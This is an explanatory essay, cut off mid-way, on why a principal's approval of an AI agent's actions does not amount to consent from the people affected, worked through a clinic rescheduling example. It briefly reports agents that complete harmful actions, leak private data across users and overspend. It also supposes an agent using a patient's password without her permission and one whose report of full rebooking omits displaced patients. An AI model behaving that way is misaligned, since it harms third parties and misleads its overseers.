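# Human approval and informed consent when an AI agent's actions affect people who were not consulted

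## The instruction, the approval and the people who were not asked

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, whose actions have effects outside the conversation where it receives its task. It sends messages, makes bookings, pays invoices or deletes records on someone's instructions. As a safeguard, developers often make the agent stop before a consequential step and wait for a human to approve it. Informed consent is an older idea that came to dominate medical practice during the twentieth century. It is permission from the person affected by an action that would otherwise wrong them.

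Often the difference does not matter in practice, because the person who approves an action is also the one it affects. Someone who lets an agent reorganise their own reading list needs nobody else's permission. The difference matters when the agent works for one person and its actions affect someone else. A manager might approve a new rota that takes away a colleague's day off, or a sales representative might approve a batch of messages to several thousand strangers. In both cases a human approved the action, but the colleague and the strangers had no say in it.

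### Principal, agent and affected person

The terms for these roles come from the law of agency, which applies when one person acts on behalf of another. The principal delegates a task, the agent carries it out under the principal's control, and the third party is whoever the agent deals with in doing so, such as a seller. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compared the legal model with the one used in computer science and found that the latter usually omits the third party, including only the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. This omission matters because a major goal of agency law is to protect third parties rather than principals, as the anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* points out.

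In what follows, the principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows, and an affected person is anyone else whose interests or rights the action affects. The second term is broader than "third party" in agency law because it includes people who have no dealings with the agent, such as a daughter who took the day off to drive her father to an appointment that the agent then moves. Using the legal terms "agent" and "principal" does not give an AI system legal status. It cannot own property or make agreements, so liability does not constrain it as it does a human agent.

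The principal can be hard to identify. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, the company that trains the model, the host that configures it, the developer that adds tools and prompts, and the user who types the request all steer what the agent does. A court assigning blame may need to distinguish between them, but for consent it is usually enough to know that none of them is the affected person.

### The clinic's Thursday

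Suppose the manager of a clinic tells an AI agent to clear Thursday for staff training. The agent can use the booking system and message patients. Forty patients have appointments that day: 30 for routine checks, 7 for follow-ups and 3 for assessments before operations the next week. Freed slots at this clinic refill within hours, so moving an appointment is hard to undo.

The principal is the clinic, which acts through its manager. The 40 patients are affected persons, and none took part in the decision to hold the training. For most of the 30, a new date is a nuisance, but a late assessment could mean that the 3 awaiting surgery do not have their operations.

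Suppose the agent draws up a plan and shows it to the manager, who clicks "approve". Approval, or sign-off, is a decision to let a particular action go ahead, made by a human with authority over the agent. The approver need not be the principal; the clinic could give the job to a senior nurse. Consent is a person's own informed and voluntary permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives its structure as A consenting to B's doing something to A, under a certain description. The person who gives permission is also the person affected. The manager's approval differs because she permits the agent to do something to forty other people.

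The words "under a certain description" also matter in practice. A patient who agrees to move a Thursday appointment to Friday has not agreed to cancel it, even if the booking system shows both as a freed slot on Thursday.

### What makes consent valid

The standard analysis of informed consent comes from bioethics. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history of the subject, reported wide agreement in the literature on five elements. The last usually goes by the name "consent" or "decision"; Faden and Beauchamp's own term for what it should involve is authorisation. Applied to one of the three patients awaiting surgery, the five look like this:

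- Disclosure: the clinic tells her that her assessment would move to the following week and that her operation might have to move too.
- Understanding: she can explain in her own words that saying yes could cost her the operation date.
- Voluntariness: nobody hints that she will lose her place on the surgical list if she says no.
- Competence: she is able to weigh the choice, as she might not be while still drowsy from a sedative.
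- Authorisation: she says that the clinic may move the appointment, rather than merely confirming that she got the message.

Faden and Beauchamp rejected this list as a definition of informed consent. They traced its emphasis on disclosure to malpractice law and medical convention, and argued that a physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent even if nobody discloses anything to her. Under their own definition, a patient or research subject gives informed consent when she has substantial understanding, is substantially free of control by others, acts intentionally, and thereby authorises a professional to do something.

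Most consent procedures miss the fourth condition. Faden and Beauchamp describe a patient, John, who goes along with a treatment plan because the doctor has ordered it. He assents without using any authority of his own, so he has not authorised the plan. A patient who texts back "OK" on learning that the clinic has moved her appointment may be in the same position, complying with a decision that someone else has already made.

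Professionals have long confused telling people with asking them. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 survey in which Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent connected it with a patient's giving permission, consenting or agreeing to treatment. Most appear to have thought of it as explaining the condition and the recommended plan. An AI agent makes this mistake easier to make, since it can explain a change to forty people in seconds, and the resulting log of sent messages looks like the record of a consent procedure.

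Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation from what they call effective consent, meaning any consent that satisfies the rules of the institution concerned. In their example, Carol, who is nineteen, agrees after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her decision is well informed, but it has no legal effect because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one. With software, the opposite failure is more likely, where a person satisfies the rule by ticking a box without understanding or authorising anything.

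According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers accept a less demanding standard, on which consent can be valid even when the person failed to take in a clear explanation, provided that whoever asked gave them a fair opportunity and committed no fraud. On that view, a patient who skims an honest message and replies "yes" may have consented, whereas Faden and Beauchamp would see no autonomous authorisation. The two sides disagree about how good the patient's decision has to be, which affects how much work a clinic has to put into its messages, but both assume that the decision is the patient's.

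### Consent as the waiver of a claim

Faden and Beauchamp restricted their definition to treatment and research, so it does not cover moving an appointment. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) explain what consent does without relying on medicine, which helps extend the idea to bookings, records and messages. They argue that consent is a communicative transaction by which people waive, in controlled and specific ways, obligations, prohibitions and rights that would otherwise stand.

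Surgery is the clearest case. Cutting into someone's body is ordinarily an assault, and the patient has a claim against everyone that they not do it. When she consents, she waives that claim for one surgeon and one operation. The claim still holds against everyone else, and it still covers anything else the surgeon might do to her while she is asleep.

Manson and O'Neill deny that consent can ever be fully specific or explicit, or that more specific consent is always ethically better. On this account, what a person needs to know depends on which claim they are setting aside. A patient who agrees to a new appointment time needs to know how the change affects her operation, but not how the booking software works.

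The account also applies to AI agents. An action can wrong a person because that person has a claim against it, and consent removes the wrong by waiving the claim. Only the claim's holder, or someone entitled to act for the holder, can waive it. The principal does not hold the affected person's claims, so the principal's approval, however careful, cannot replace that person's consent.

Faden and Beauchamp's analysis of authorisation supports the same conclusion. They write that a person who authorises an action uses whatever right, power or control he or she has in the situation to give someone else the right to act. The clinic manager controls staff time, rooms and the booking system, and she can pass that control on to the agent, but not a permission she never had. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty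 experts, leaves open whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders who never dealt with it. The waiver account offers at least the start of an answer, which is that the bystander's consent is what counts where the bystander has a claim.

When applied to the clinic, the argument is weakest at its first step, that a patient has a claim to a particular appointment slot. An action can seriously affect someone's interests without infringing a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of organ waiting lists, which can be legitimate even when a patient badly wants the next organ and refuses to wait. A clinic could likewise say that it controls its own timetable and that patients know appointments sometimes move. This seems broadly right for the routine checks, as long as patients get decent notice. It is much less convincing for the three surgical patients, who have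 arranged their lives around a date the clinic gave them and stand to lose more than a convenient hour. The argument shows only that the manager cannot consent for patients where their consent is necessary, not that all forty must agree.

People can also let someone else decide for them. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient might authorise a physician to make all further decisions about treatment, and the law lets proxies decide for patients who lack the capacity. If a patient had told the clinic to put her wherever there was room, the manager could rely on that, but the manager's job title alone does not give her the power to decide for patients.

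Finally, the clinic may sometimes have good reason to go ahead without consent that it would normally need, for example if a pipe burst on Wednesday night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an organ donation policy may rest on the view that other values sometimes defeat consent rights, in which case nobody has to pretend that consent took place. Similarly, the clinic could record "We moved these patients without asking, because the building was unsafe", which is a defensible entry, whereas "Approved" would hide the fact that the patients were not asked.

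### What approval can still do

Approval is still useful, most commonly for catching errors. Suppose the agent's plan frees all forty slots on Thursday but doesn't close the day to new bookings. Other patients would fill the slots within hours, and the clinic would have disrupted forty people for a training day that cannot take place. An approver who reads the plan has a chance to notice the omission before any message goes out.

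Approval can also confirm scope, the set of actions that an instruction covers. Instructions to human agents are also incomplete, and Riedl and Desai explain that the law gives an agent implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100 may choose the courier, but exceeds its authority if it spends $150. Software agents get this wrong in practice, as when a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. "Clear Thursday" is far more ambiguous than a grocery order. It could mean cancelling every appointment, moving every appointment, or moving only those that can safely wait, and the manager may not have known about the pre-operative assessments when she gave the instruction. If the request for approval mentions the assessments, she can say which of these she meant.

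Lastly, a person who approves an action takes on some of the responsibility for it, according to Faden and Beauchamp's analysis of authorisation. The manager who approves the plan answers for it, including the decision not to ask the patients first. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on what she could know and do. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems and putting them right. A manager who sees only the line "40 appointments to be rescheduled" has the authority to approve the plan but lacks the facts she needs to assess it.

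An approver who has the facts can do a lot for the affected people, such as keeping the three assessments as scheduled or holding the whole plan until those patients have replied. The patients' consent does not replace her approval, however. Even if all forty agreed to another day, the agent would still need someone at the clinic to decide that the clinic should close.

### Agents with one user

Most current agents have no obvious place for the patients. Their developers organise information and authority around one primary user, a design choice that *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the "single-user assumption". *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to how developers train language models. Training conversations usually have one role for the system's standing instructions,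 one for "the user" and one for the assistant. If several people write to the model, the software typically pastes their messages together under the single user role, with names attached. Training on human feedback commonly reduces everyone's preferences to one reward score.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks involving several users, such as handling conflicting orders from a chief executive and an engineer, or requests for salary data from people with and without permission to see it. The models followed instructions noticeably less well when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. *Harness-MU* (2026), which proposes a control system for agents with many users, also describes standard agent designs as implicitly assuming a single user.

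Some researchers have begun to study agents that deal with outsiders, but mostly from the principal's side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) notes that consumer products already place restaurant and appointment calls to people other than the user. It focuses on the risk that the person on the other end may flatter or pressure the agent into giving away something the principal did not authorise. That worry is reasonable, but it treats the outsider as a source of risk and leaves aside any claims the outsider might have against the principal.

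Support for several users would not by itself solve the clinic's problem either. In the formal model of Yang and colleagues, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises the sum of *wᵢUᵢ(a)* over all users *i*, where *Uᵢ* measures how well the action serves a user and *wᵢ* is that user's priority. An explicit policy rules some actions out. A patient who has never written to the agent is not a user, so the sum includes no *U* or *w* for her. Her interests can still affect the choice through the policy, if the clinic has written a rule about appointments before surgery, or through the manager's preferences, if the manager knows that she is on Thursday's list.

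## Finding out whom an action affects

Before the agent acts, the clinic needs a list of the people the agent's plan affects. The planned actions are a better guide to this than the instruction, "clear Thursday", which doesn't mention anyone. The agent will read forty patient records, move forty bookings, send forty messages and close a day in the diary, and each step affects a different set of people.

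### A procedure for making the list

The agent should write out every action it intends to take before it takes any of them. Someone then asks five questions about each action:

1. Who receives something? This covers everyone the agent writes to, calls or bills, and anyone likely to see the message on the way, such as a relative who shares the recipient's phone.
2. Whose information does the agent use? An email thread contains details about the people who wrote in it, and often about people they discussed.
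3. Who shares the resource? *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for the other customers. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it.
4. Who loses an opportunity? Someone else would have taken the slot, the last ticket or the discount. These people are easy to miss because no system keeps a record of the booking they never got to make.
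5. Does the action reach the wider public? It does if the agent changes published opening hours or posts a review, for example.

Each entry should state what the person stands to lose and how the clinic could contact them. Some entries will name individuals and others only groups. Chen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already requires an assessment for certain high-risk uses that considers which categories of people a system is likely to affect. Knowing the category can be enough to decide whether to go ahead, but the clinic has to identify the individuals in it to contact them. The list applies only to a particular plan, so if the agent switches from moving appointments to cancelling them, someone has to go through the questions again.

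### How agents reach people who never asked for them

The review in which Chen and colleagues described the single-user assumption can also be used to check these questions. They screened 3,470 records, kept 58 studies, and extracted 118 "risk instances", each a traceable case in which an assistant organised around one user involved someone else and created a risk.

Researchers found five pathways by which an AI assistant can affect more than one person. Several people may use the same assistant, or one person's assistant may write to and negotiate with others on that person's behalf. Separate users may also depend on the same underlying system. In one case, two people ran an application in separate sessions, but both sessions used a temporary data store that did not distinguish between them. The last two pathways involve people who never use the assistant. Their details may be in a user's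 mailbox or files, or a microphone or camera may pick them up.

The review also sorts the risks into five kinds:

- Assistants confuse who said what, and attach one person's history to another.
- They carry private information from one person's context into another's.
- They coordinate groups badly. Some scheduling agents committed to a plan before finding out whether everyone involved was available.
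- They lose track of who has authority, so that an invalid approval can end in a real booking.
- They disturb the social setting around them. In one case, someone impersonating a user got an agent to broadcast false claims about another person.

Most of this research concerns people who deal with the assistant directly. Of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues counted, 100 involve such people and 23 involve people affected only indirectly. Chen and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often harm occurs. The imbalance is still a reason for care when listing the people affected, because those whom researchers have studied least are also the ones a clinic is most likely to overlook. A person who would have phoned on Monday for a Thursday slot does not fit easily into any of the five pathways, so the procedure covers lost opportunities separately.

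Only 32 of the 118 instances came with a response that anyone had implemented or tested. The tested measures for consent and bystander control mostly limit what a device captures or shares, for example by cropping camera images, so they do little for someone whose appointment an agent has moved.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as email, Slack and WhatsApp. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, use the term "asymmetric consent" for a common situation in which one account holder decides to connect the agent, but the messages and documents it can then access belong to many people. In their example, an employee connects OpenClaw to a shared team workspace and asks it to summarise discussions and draft follow-up messages. She stays within her formal permissions, but her colleagues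 may not know that an agent is combining their comments and schedules and acting on the result.

The same thing can happen between users of one agent. Jin and colleagues imagine a student who tells a laboratory's shared agent that he will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. When another student asks who is free on Friday, his private information may shape the answer. Both cases are hypothetical, so they do not show how common the problem is, but neither depends on an attacker. They suggest that the second question in the procedure should cover everyone whose information the agent can reach, including people not mentioned in the task.

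Noticing the people an action affects does not guarantee that anyone will help them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the items it examined, but this rarely led anyone to notify those people or give them a way to challenge the action.

### Which effects count

Answering the five questions literally would produce an endless list of people. If the list includes the daughter who drives her father to the clinic, it could also include her employer and the employer's customers, so someone has to decide which effects are worth writing down.

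Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, approached the question through interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he explained an interest as a stake, which literally means the amount a gambler risks on an outcome. A person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose depending on how it goes. Feinberg allowed that this definition may be circular, but thought it useful because the word "stake" shows the connection between interests and risks.

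Feinberg's later book, *Harm to others* (1984), concerns the harm principle, the view that preventing harm to other people is a legitimate purpose of criminal law. A mere setback to someone's interests is too broad a test for that purpose. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, defends an account modelled on Feinberg's, on which an event harms a person when it *wrongfully* sets back her interests. Cohen adds that people can feel hurt by a discussion that does not harm them.

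The extra word excludes people who lose something they had no claim to, like the patients on an organ waiting list. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, illustrates John Stuart Mill's view with the example of a colleague who misses out on a promotion. A stranger who would have booked a slot on Thursday is in much the same position.

The clinic can list all setbacks at this stage, not only wrongs, and decide later which of them would wrong someone who had not consented. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, argued that if any negative effect counts as harm, the harm principle fails to protect individual liberty, since the state could then interfere with too much. That is a good objection to a broad test for coercion, but making a list coerces nobody. However, the list becomes very long.

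### Does the list include everyone?

Democratic theorists have met the same difficulty with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern version, thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available. He also saw that it might extend participation beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to take part in US elections.

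Robert Goodin, a political theorist, accepted a conclusion of this kind in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. As Fung and Gray report his argument, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. The word "possibly" makes the group enormous, but it is hard to remove because nobody knows whom a decision will actually affect until it is made. A list drawn up beforehand must therefore include everyone whom any available option might affect. At the clinic, the three patients awaiting surgery belong on the list even though one option is to leave their assessments alone. If the list also covers the indirect effects of every option, it can safely leave out few people.

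Goodin was writing about governments, so applying the principle to a clinic takes a further step, though many other contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend it to companies, associations or individuals. Researchers in technology design face a similar problem. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) recall a definition from management theory on which a stakeholder is anyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or be affected by it. They ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when AI systems are open to the public.

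One reply keeps the principle but gives people influence in proportion to their stakes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With one vote each, every proposal fails by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass. A person's share of the vote is *sᵢ* / Σ*sⱼ*, where *sᵢ* is that person's stake and the sum runs over everyone the decision affects. With illustrative stakes of 10, 1 and 1, the person with the largest stake has 10/12 of the vote, or about 83 percent.

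Goodin and Tanasoca object that this would give more votes to people who own more. They would give everyone the same total voting power, which each person could divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby concede that wealth could sometimes bring influence under their scheme, but deny that the strength of an interest depends on the amount of money involved. A few poor people about to lose a site important to their traditional way of life may together have a stronger interest than a billionaire with an investment to protect.

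For the clinic, proportionality makes it much less important to identify everyone with a tiny stake, because leaving one of them out does that person very little harm. Most of the effort should go into finding people with large stakes. But a weighted vote is still not consent. If one patient has a stake of 20 and thirty others have a stake of 1 each, the others can outvote her, but their votes do not waive any claim she has to her assessment.

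Another option is to count fewer kinds of interest. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice and the All Affected Principle*, ties inclusion to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Losing an operation would plausibly qualify, but a later date for a routine check probably would not. Affected people could also have a weaker form of influence than a vote. Fung and Gray mention a duty on decision makers to review how their decisions affect people's interests, which a clinic could meet even for people it cannot name.

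The law of negligence offers a more practical limit. Under *Donoghue* (1932), people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", the people their actions closely affect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that foreseeability is a difficult test for people who use agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt. The steps a task obviously requires are easier to foresee. This is another reason to have the agent write out its plan, since the manager can then foresee steps she would not have guessed from her instruction.

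One workable rule for when to stop looking for affected people considers both how directly an action affects them and how much they could lose. The clinic lists everyone the action affects directly, and traces indirect effects only where someone could lose their health, income, legal rights or something else they could not get back.

### The clinic's list

Applied to the plan for Thursday, the procedure finds at least these people beyond the forty patients:

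| Who | How the plan affects them | How the clinic could find them |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and carers | They have taken time off to bring a patient | By asking the patient |
| People who share a patient's phone | They may read a message about a medical appointment | Some numbers appear on more than one record |
| Interpreters and transport drivers | They lose work or make a wasted journey | Their bookings are linked to the appointment |
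| Surgical staff expecting the three patients | They may have to rearrange operations | Referral letters name the hospital |
| Other patients awaiting surgery | Their own dates may move | Only the hospital knows who they are |
| People who need an appointment soon | They wait longer | The diary shows roughly how many, but no names |
| Receptionists and clinicians | They handle the calls and the extra appointments | The staff rota |
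| People who arrive without an appointment | They find the clinic closed | Nobody can identify them in advance |

It is easy to underestimate the effect on people who need an appointment soon. The clinic loses forty appointments however the agent rearranges the diary. If the agent moves all forty patients into later slots, they take places that other people would have used, unless the clinic adds hours. The agent could truthfully report that it had rebooked every patient, but the report would leave out the people who now have to wait instead.

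The stopping rule removes the daughter's employer from the list. It keeps the other patients awaiting surgery because a postponed operation could harm their health, even though the plan affects them only through the hospital. The clinic can also use the list to improve the plan before anyone asks for permission. For example, once it notices the shared phones, it can send a message that says only "please call us about Thursday".

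### Can software make the list?

A model can sort an agent's tools into those that affect other people and those that do not. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent discovers a new tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then assigns labels. One label, "externality", records whether the tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

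To test the labels, Yan had three people independently classify 120 tools, used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions, and kept the other 100 for the test. On those 100, the model agreed with the human consensus about externality 86.9 percent of the time. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools in the set, so agreement on ordinary ones might be higher. When Yan ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, five received different externality labels on different runs, while each of ten clear tools got the same label every time.

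Yan then simulated how labelling errors would affect a rule that an agent must "never" take a certain type of action, such as deleting or sending something. The rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. These figures are based on the labels for types of action, not the externality label. Referring low-confidence cases to a human reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 percent. Yan concluded that the labelling was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The paper's study of 113 people instead used fixed labels checked by a researcher.

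Even a perfect label would not identify the people an action affects. The model classifies what a tool can do in general, without using the details of a particular call, so a tool for moving appointments gets the same label whether the agent is moving a routine check or an assessment before surgery. Externality also covers money and physical effects, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that another person is involved. The details of the call would identify the patient, but not her daughter, the interpreter or whoever would have taken the slot. The label is more useful for deciding when somebody at the clinic needs to go through the five questions.

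A model that reads the records could draft some of the answers, though it may not look in the right place or act on what it finds. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each task, some fact showed that the requested action would harm a person. When the fact was on a page the agent had to pass through, DeepSeek's model received that page in every run, yet between 39 and 87 percent of its runs ended with the harmful action. When the fact was in an extra email that the task did not require, agents opened the email in at most 6 percent of runs. They stopped in eight of the nine runs where they opened it, but nine runs are too few to show that reading the email made the difference.

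At the clinic, the surgery date may be in a referral letter that the agent doesn't need to open to move a booking. A staff member should therefore check the three patients' letters while making the list, whatever the agent's draft contains.

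## Deciding which actions need approval or consent

The clinic now has a list of planned actions and the people each one affects. If the agent asked for approval of every action, the manager could spend longer responding than she would have spent rearranging the diary herself, but if it never asked, forty patients would get messages that nobody at the clinic had read. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the same dilemma for agents in general in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Users who see too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex, while too few requests allow damage that nobody can undo.

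There are two tests for deciding when the agent should stop and ask. The first compares the loss that asking is likely to prevent with the burden of asking. The second checks whether the action would infringe a claim that belongs to someone other than the principal. The first is mainly for deciding when the agent needs approval, and the second for deciding when it needs consent. They sometimes give different results for the same action.

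### The cost test

Suppose the agent is about to move one appointment. Let *p* be the chance that the move is a mistake and *L* the total loss if it is, which makes the expected loss *p* × *L*. An approver who catches a share *r* of mistakes reduces this to (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, but asking costs *c* in time and delay. Asking is worthwhile when the reduction is larger than the cost:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

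Suppose 2 percent of the agent's moves are mistakes (*p* = 0.02), the manager catches 60 percent of them (*r* = 0.6), and each request costs £2 of her time. A mistake with a routine check costs the clinic £20 in staff time and has no other effect. Asking saves 0.6 × 0.02 × £20 = £0.24 on average, which is less than the £2 it costs, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

A mistake with a pre-operative assessment costs the clinic the same £20, but it also costs the patient £500 in lost wages, a wasted journey and a later operation. The total loss is £520 and asking saves £6.24, so the agent should ask. With these values of *p*, *r* and *c*, asking breaks even at a loss of about £167.

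The only difference between the two cases is the patient's £500. An agent that counted only the clinic's losses would set *L* at £20 both times and never ask, so *L* has to include everyone's losses. Negligence law has a similar formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that would have cost them less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

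The formula can be misleading when the approver is careless. If the manager catches only 10 percent of mistakes, asking her about the pre-operative patient saves £1.04 but costs £2. This means only that this approver is not worth asking. It does not justify the agent going ahead, because the patient and the clinic still face an expected loss of £10.40. The clinic could find a better approver or leave the assessment where it is.

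The patient herself might be a better person to ask, since she knows when her operation is. Suppose she would catch 95 percent of mistakes and a phone call costs £5. Asking her saves £9.88, or £4.88 after paying for the call, compared with £4.24 from asking the original manager. So the cost test can favour asking the affected person, but only because she is well informed. If the hospital sent the clinic a reliable list of operation dates, the test would give no reason to call her.

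The result of the test also depends on whether the agent applies it to single actions or to the whole plan. Moving one routine check without asking looks sensible, because asking would save only £0.24. Asking about all thirty would save £7.20, which is well worth £2 if the manager can check the list that quickly. An agent that considered each move separately would never ask. Huang and Zhou raise a similar concern about actions that are safe individually but dangerous together, and recommend fixed limits on what an agent can do, such as budget caps. The clinic could require the agent to stop after moving five appointments.

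Asking for approval costs more than it may seem. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey about one bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the agent's variable running costs, while the model's text processing made up 20 to 25 percent. Pan notes that the figures will differ elsewhere. Wrong refusals also cost money. If the manager blocks 5 percent of sound moves and each wrong refusal costs £10, that adds about £0.49 to the average cost of a request.

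Few clinics could estimate *p* or *L* for each action, so designers sort actions into categories in advance, based on whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Huang and Zhou's "approval gate" uses rules to block dangerous actions and automatically allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a human. At the clinic, the agent could read the diary without approval but could never cancel a pre-operative assessment. It would need the manager's approval to move an appointment, because the old slot refills within hours.

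### The claims test

The approval gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do. Another reason to ask is that an action can wrong someone by violating a claim she has not waived, as Manson and O'Neill's account of consent implies. To apply the claims test, someone at the clinic checks each planned action to see whether anyone other than the clinic has a claim against it. If so, they check whether that person has already waived the claim for this action, as a patient might have done by telling the clinic to fit her in anywhere. If she hasn't, they decide whether the clinic needs her permission first or may act and make amends later.

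*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers the standard vocabulary for that last choice. It discusses entitlements, which are roughly what Manson and O'Neill call claims, and the different ways the law protects them.

Under a property rule, nobody may take an entitlement unless its holder agrees to the price. A homeowner, for example, can refuse any offer. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage the entitlement without the holder's agreement if they pay an amount set by a court or another third party. A government that needs the land for a road can take the same house on these terms. Calabresi and Melamed added a category of inalienable entitlements, which the law does not let people sell.

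Property rules sometimes require a bargain that nobody can make. Drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a town that wants to turn land with a thousand owners into a park. Any one owner could hold out for a very high price, so the park might never open even if the townspeople value it more than the owners value the land. A liability rule solves this problem by letting an outsider set the price, but that price may be too low, especially for something the holder values more than most people would.

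They also used the distinction to explain why the law does not treat theft as a debt. If thieves only had to pay for what they took, they could turn any property rule into a liability rule by taking first. An organisation does something similar when its agent acts without permission and it offers refunds to anyone who complains. It has decided for itself that compensation is enough, and it benefits whenever people don't notice what happened.

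In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American political philosopher Robert Nozick asked why people should not be free to cross any of one another's moral boundaries, provided they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than before. One of his answers was that if anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would compensate you for the worry. Another was that a person who can refuse can bargain for a share of the gains from a deal, whereas full compensation only brings her back to where she started. Some losses, such as death, are also beyond compensation.

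Nozick was more willing to allow a boundary crossing with compensation when getting consent beforehand would be impossible or very expensive and the prospect would not frighten people. The clinic could apply this reasoning to the thirty routine checks, because people generally do not dread a new date for a check-up and a few patients may be hard to reach by Thursday. It could give these patients notice, offer a good alternative and pay for any wasted journey. The reasoning does not apply to the three patients awaiting surgery. The clinic can phone them for a few pounds, and a patient who knows that software may move her assessment at any time has reason to worry even if it never does.

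The claims test differs from the cost test, even though Nozick also takes costs into account. Under the cost test, if asking is not worthwhile, the agent acts and the clinic owes nobody anything. On Nozick's view, a high cost of asking can at most allow the clinic to compensate the patient instead of getting her permission. The clinic still owes her that compensation, and she can claim it only if she finds out what happened.

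### Where the tests disagree

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein describes a wrong that does no harm. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home and naps in your bed. He puts his own bedding over yours, damages nothing, and leaves before you get back. You are no worse off and may never find out, but he still needed your permission.

An agent at the clinic could do something similar. Suppose a patient once gave the receptionist her password for the hospital's patient portal so that he could print a referral letter, and the password is still in her notes. The agent needs her operation date. It could log in, read the date and log out without opening anything else. Assume the password cannot leak and the date will only help the clinic avoid a mistake. Then *L* is zero, and the cost test gives no reason to ask her, however little effort asking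 takes. But she shared the password only so that the receptionist could print the letter, and nobody has asked her whether the agent may use it to look up the date.

The cost test would still fail to protect the patient's claim to control her own account if *L* included a value for the intrusion itself. If that value were high enough, the agent would have to ask, but asking the manager would meet the requirement, and the manager cannot waive the patient's claim. The test would also permit the intrusion whenever the benefit to the clinic was large enough, which amounts to replacing a property rule with a liability rule.

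The tests can also give different results when an action has a high expected loss but overrides no one's claim. Closing the clinic on Thursday means a longer wait for people who need an appointment soon, and some of them could become seriously ill, but probably none of them has a claim to a slot that day. The manager should think carefully before approving the closure, but she does not need consent from people who have not yet called.

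| Planned action | Is asking worth its cost? | Does another person have a claim? | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the training to the manager's own diary | No | No | Nothing further |
| Close Thursday to new bookings | Yes | Probably not | The manager's approval |
| Use a patient's portal password to read her operation date | No | Yes | Permission from the patient, and perhaps the hospital |
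| Move a pre-operative assessment | Yes | Yes | The patient's consent and the manager's approval |

It makes sense to apply the claims test first, because a low expected loss does not remove the need for someone's permission. Expected loss still matters after the person agrees, because the agent may move her appointment to the wrong day. When it is unclear whether a patient has a claim, as with many appointment slots, the clinic should ask the patient if that takes little effort, and otherwise set a general policy.

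### When the user's permission is not enough

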